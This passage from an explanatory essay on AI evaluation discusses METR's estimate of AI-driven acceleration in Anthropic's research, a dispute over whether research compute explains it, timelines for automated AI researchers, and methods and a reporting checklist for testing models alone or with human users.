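Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates a similar figure. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and the computing doesn't speed up, labour has to rise four to nine times, the square of that increase. Later improvements are also harder to find, so Cotra estimates that labour has to rise roughly tenfold. But this calculation assumes METR's doubling, so it isn't separate evidence that progress has doubled.

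METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

That guess has already influenced forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert it into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which matches 2^0.8. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before METR's report, the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

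Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reprinted by ETV Bharat (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and tokens. That is some reason to trust METR's judgement, but METR says the public has to rely on it more than is ideal.

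**The dispute over spending.** The main challenge to the 80% is that Anthropic may also have spent much more on computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they can test K times as many ideas, so the company has a strong incentive to buy K times as much research compute. If it does, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. AI's direct help accounts for 55% of this speedup and the added compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help and 36% to compute. AI's direct contribution, calculated the same way as the earlier figure of 1.7, then falls to 2^0.44, or about 1.36 times.

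The argument also reduces the gain in labour productivity that a forecaster has to assume. In this model, doubling software progress requires researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as productive if compute grows in proportion.

This split depends on compute costing the same however much Anthropic buys. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports from the post's own tests of that assumption that AI's share of the joint credit would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. The summary also quotes staff who describe trying many more experiments at once, which fits Tadepalli's account. However, neither the model nor the quotations show how much research compute Anthropic added. METR's public statement about training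 compute doesn't settle this, because training a model and running experiments are separate uses.

The two sides may also mean different things by "due to AI". If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the company would have had less reason to do so without AI. A forecaster asking what would have happened without AI should count that compute as an effect of AI. A regulator considering a limit on research compute should count it separately, and Tadepalli thinks the result favours such limits.

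METR's public evidence gives forecasters enough reason to take faster progress seriously, but the 80% figure is a much weaker basis for a forecast. Anthropic could help resolve the dispute by publishing how quickly its research compute has grown. Anyone who uses METR's doubling should also report the baseline period, the choice of break, the unreleased models and the extent of the redactions.

The threshold has the same problem. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed it, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. The review's two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning.

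### Testing models alone or with people

Most published tests still leave out the user. Kulveit and colleagues want the field to give much more weight to how well people and AI work together. They would measure the team's results, effects on the person (such as learning and mental effort), and how well the two communicate and recover from misunderstandings.

Their case is partly about accuracy, because a test without a user cannot show whether a model asks useful questions or expresses doubt clearly. It is also about incentives, because developers improve whatever benchmarks measure. Tests of models working alone may therefore encourage developers to build systems that replace workers instead of tools that help them. Someone who rejects the argument about incentives could still want team tests for choosing an assistant.

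Wang, Yang and colleagues make a similar case for coding agents and propose measures of the interaction itself. These cover whether the agent understands what the user wants, responds to redirection, improves with experience and produces work that people can check. The researchers define this last quality, verifiability, as the expected agreement between a person's verdict and the correct one.

The definition needs care because counting correct verdicts can favor a reviewer who reads nothing. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, of which 80 are correct. A reviewer who approves 72 of the correct changes and rejects five of the 20 incorrect ones gives the right verdict 77 times. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 80 times. Averaging each reviewer's success rates on correct and incorrect changes puts the first reviewer ahead, with 57.5% against 50%. An evaluator should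 also record the review time, which the definition leaves out.

People who prefer to test models alone can argue that it costs less, is easier to repeat and gives a result that does not depend on the user. Suppose the standard deviation of people's completion times is half the average. A trial with users would then need about 390 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. At $100 a session, comparing two models would cost about $78,000. People also learn between trials, so if they do better with next year's model, some of the gain may come from their own experience. An evaluator can run last year's model again under the same conditions, but the same users will be more experienced than they were the first time.

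Kulveit and colleagues accept that team tests cost more, and suggest reducing the cost with shared platforms, crowdsourcing and AI models that simulate users. The simulated users are the weakest part of the proposal. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such users probably under-represent the fatigue, bias and variety of real people, and in the medical trial, simulated users failed to predict the mistakes that human participants made.

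Kulveit and colleagues would still test models on their own for basic screening, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. They would add simulated users during product development and real participants before important deployments. That is a sensible default for developers who release several models a year. It would be a mistake for a buyer to stop at screening, or for a forecaster to replace a long series of repeatable scores with trials whose participants keep changing.

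### A reporting checklist

Readers need the same seven pieces of information to judge a result, whichever test the evaluator chooses. The examples come from the accounting firm's trial of two assistants.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task source | Where the tasks came from and who chose them | 200 jobs drawn at random from last quarter's work |
| Harness | The software, tools and settings around the model | Each vendor's standard app, with access to the firm's ledger |
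| Budget | Limits on tokens, money, time and attempts, and how often runs reached them | One attempt and $5 per job; three jobs reached the limit |
| Human time counted | Which activities count, and how the evaluator treats pauses | Instructions, checking and repairs, including pauses spent reading |
| Success rule | Who judges the work, by what standard, and whether help is allowed | A partner who doesn't know which assistant was used would send it to the client; corrections allowed |
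| Who was left out | Missing people, tasks and failed runs | Two staff who declined to take part, and all jobs for new clients |
| Uncertainty | The likely range, and which errors it covers | 6 minutes saved per job (1.8 to 10.2), covering sampling error only |
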